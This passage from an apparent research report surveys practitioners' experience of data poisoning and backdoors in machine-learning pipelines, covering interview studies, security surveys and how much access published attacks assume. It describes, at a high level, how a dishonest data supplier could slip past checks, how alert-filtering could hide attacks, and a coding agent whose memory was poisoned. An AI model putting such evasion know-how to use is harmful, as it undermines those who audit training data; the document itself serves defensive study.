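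Participants wanted to trace a decision back to the model and then to the data. This was difficult partly because, although each team could explain its own source, model or check, no one was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

The same gap would help a dishonest supplier avoid detection, even if every stage worked as designed. Data engineers might confirm that the supplier's files are valid, the selector might rank them highly, and the data scientists might see normal accuracy after training. CONCERT's supplier check might reveal the attack, but it needs figures for both the pool and the selected data, and neither the intake team nor the training team has both by default.

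### What gets into the pool

Participants also cared whether data was real or generated by a model. One explained that if a team generates synthetic samples from a few real ones, the new samples cluster around the originals and don't cover the boundaries between classes. The dataset grows, but the model learns little more about the cases hardest to separate. Another participant, who worked on foundation models, called AI-generated text "silver data" at best and worried about models training endlessly on their own output.

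Other practitioners preferred generated data for some purposes. One trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, which were unreliable. Another used artificial scenarios to cover events too rare to record. Thresholds also differed between training and validation data. A selector can apply such a rule only if each sample's provenance shows how it was made.

A selection method cannot choose samples that are missing from the pool. A participant who managed a vehicle-data product gave the example of severe crashes, which often destroy the equipment that should record them. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still miss the most serious 10%, which the participant said include 95% of fatal accidents. A diversity-based selector would select a varied set of the recorded crashes, but its output would not show that the worst ones were missing.

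Teams building foundation models may first filter data by its legal status. One participant's organisation accepted only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, but found it impossible to know the legal status of everything at the scale of a foundation model's training data. Automotive participants gave less weight to privacy law than to calibrated sensors and representative data. A legal check requires a record of where each sample came from, and a team could also use that record to investigate poisoning.

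Deleting poisoned records does not change a model that has already trained on them. The same problem arises under the EU's data protection law, which lets a person ask a company to delete their data. One participant explained why deletion may not be enough, using the example of a simple regression line. A line already fitted to a person's data point still predicts that person's value after the company deletes the point.

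### Older interviews describe many of the same problems

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in mid-2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. The practitioners were based in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, and worked on high-stakes uses of AI such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. The researchers call a chain of events in which a problem with data causes growing harm later on a *data cascade*. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

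In one example, developers trained eye disease detection models on noise-free images. The models were accurate in development but failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. A quality filter that discards dusty images could cause the same failure. Signs of a cascade tended to appear late, and teams then had to repeat expensive work or abandon the project. Sambasivan and colleagues blamed incentives that reward building models more than looking after data, and judged most cascades avoidable. The percentages describe people recruited for their work in demanding fields, so they are not industry-wide rates.

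A second set of interviews, with 18 machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022, focused on keeping models running. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues first reported them in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) and gave a fuller account in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). The two papers describe the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

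Retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and no one had a scientific procedure for choosing them. One engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another team's training runs took three to four hours, so it started a new one whenever the last finished. On such a schedule, a poisoned sample could reach a deployed model within hours, often before the correct answers needed to judge the model's predictions arrived. One engineer waited at least two weeks for those answers.

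Several teams validated their data with rules on ranges, missing values and formats, but had difficulty deciding when a change should trigger an alert. An engineer at a large company said nobody knew how to set the thresholds. After the engineer who wrote the rules left, colleagues struggled to understand them.

False alarms made this worse. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that people typically ignored most of them. New staff found their first on-call shifts so confusing that one team had them shadow a colleague until they knew the usual patterns. Another project at the same company used a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. Such a model would learn to hide the kinds of alerts people ignore, so an attack that triggered only those alerts could go unnoticed.

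Teams also used production failures to decide which data to collect. At one small company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then gathered similar examples for validation. An autonomous-vehicle engineer described using bugs reported by users to decide how to change the data. This resembles active learning, with failures in place of an acquisition function. It is sensible maintenance, but an outsider who can cause or report failures may be able to influence which data the team looks for next. The engineers didn't report any such attack.

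Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* and traced most of the problems they heard about to poor tools, organisational difficulties or gaps in knowledge. Much of this recurs among the 2026 participants, whose teams still have more data than they can inspect and still lose track of problems between stages. One engineer interviewed in 2021–22 was already using models to check outsourced labels. The new points from the 2026 participants mostly concern data that models generate, the legal status of training data, and what AI agents keep in memory. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth. One described a coding agent that behaved strangely after something had "infiltrated" its memory, until the team cleared it.

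### How many have met poisoning

The interviews on data quality barely cover deliberate attacks, but several security studies cover them directly. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would harm them most, more than chose any other attack, and four chose backdoors. Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer lacked the tools to protect their systems. One security analyst said the attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, so the average company may have been even less prepared.

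Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 29% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and this group was more concerned about them than the rest. General knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference to concern about poisoning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) similarly found no correlation between a background in machine learning and concern about its security. A company therefore can't assume that its data scientists will think about attacks on a data-selection method.

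In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of respondents said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. That figure is far too high as an estimate of poisoning, because many respondents, when asked for details, gave vague answers or described data breaches and ordinary computer attacks. Only five people described attacks on machine learning, and two of those attacks were poisoning. One of the two respondents who reported poisoning gave no useful detail. The other said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. This resembles the malicious annotator that Lin and colleagues simulated.

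Another respondent described an accident that resembled poisoning. One family of malware had become too common in the training data, which the respondent blamed on a badly configured filter, and the new model performed worse than the last. From the model's behaviour alone, the team could easily have suspected an attack.

Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their data (14 answers). Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them, and five relied on people checking the data. Human checking is a weak defence against altered images, since the annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most of them. Keeping outsiders away from the data does not protect against labelling contractors, who have access as part of their job.

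Self-reports cannot show how often poisoning happens, because people can only report attacks they notice. In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers spread so widely around 50 that the researchers could not use them.

Surveys also can't show whether a defence works. In the 2022 survey, people who had encountered circumventions reported more protective measures, probably because organisations add protections after an incident. But a reader could mistake this correlation for evidence that protections attract attacks. Measuring a control's effect requires an experiment that applies it to only some of the data.

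### Access in practice and in the laboratory

The later survey is the best source on how realistic the laboratory attacks are. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said it was public. The rest mostly gave other answers or none.

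Grosse and colleagues compared practitioners' answers with an earlier review of published attacks. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered 10–30%. Practitioners' teams tended to take either a large part of their data from public sources or little to none, so the 10–30% range that the attack papers studied most was the least common. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many attacks assume too much access.

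This criticism applies less to newer attacks, since ALA poisoned at most 1% of the pool and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. The amount of poison is therefore no longer the main reason to doubt that such attacks could happen. Needing to know or control certain things is often a bigger obstacle for the attacker, as the table shows.

| What the attacker needs | Example | What practitioners reported in 2023 |
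|---|---|---|
| The current model's parameters | ALA | 7.7% make the model public |
| A very large number of queries | Double-Cross, up to 520,000 by one estimate | About 17% allow unlimited queries or more than 100,000 |
| Knowledge of a public feature extractor | Müller and Böttinger | 48.1% fine-tune third-party models |
| Control of content at a public source | Expired domains, Wikipedia edits | At least 42% of those with closed training data take some from public sources |
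| A place among the suppliers of instruction data | Ren and colleagues | The survey did not ask |

The columns match only loosely. A third-party model may not be public, and fine-tuning one may change its feature extractor, a change that defeated Müller and Böttinger's attack. Taking data from public sources also doesn't mean that one attacker controls much of it.

The survey could also underestimate outsiders' access, because its questions were about the finished training data, while an attack on a selector begins in the candidate pool. An engineer at the marketplace could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access, since no seller can open the training set. But any seller can upload a photograph, which the selector may then add to the training set.

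The researchers collected the answers from April to July 2023 and did not invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The sample therefore provides little evidence about teams that buy or download instruction data to fine-tune language models. In Ren and colleagues' attack, the supplier only needs to be an accepted contributor to the pool and have a reasonable copy of the selector. For studying this attack, it would be more useful to ask practitioners how many outside parties contribute to the pool and whether anyone records how much of each party's data the selector keeps.
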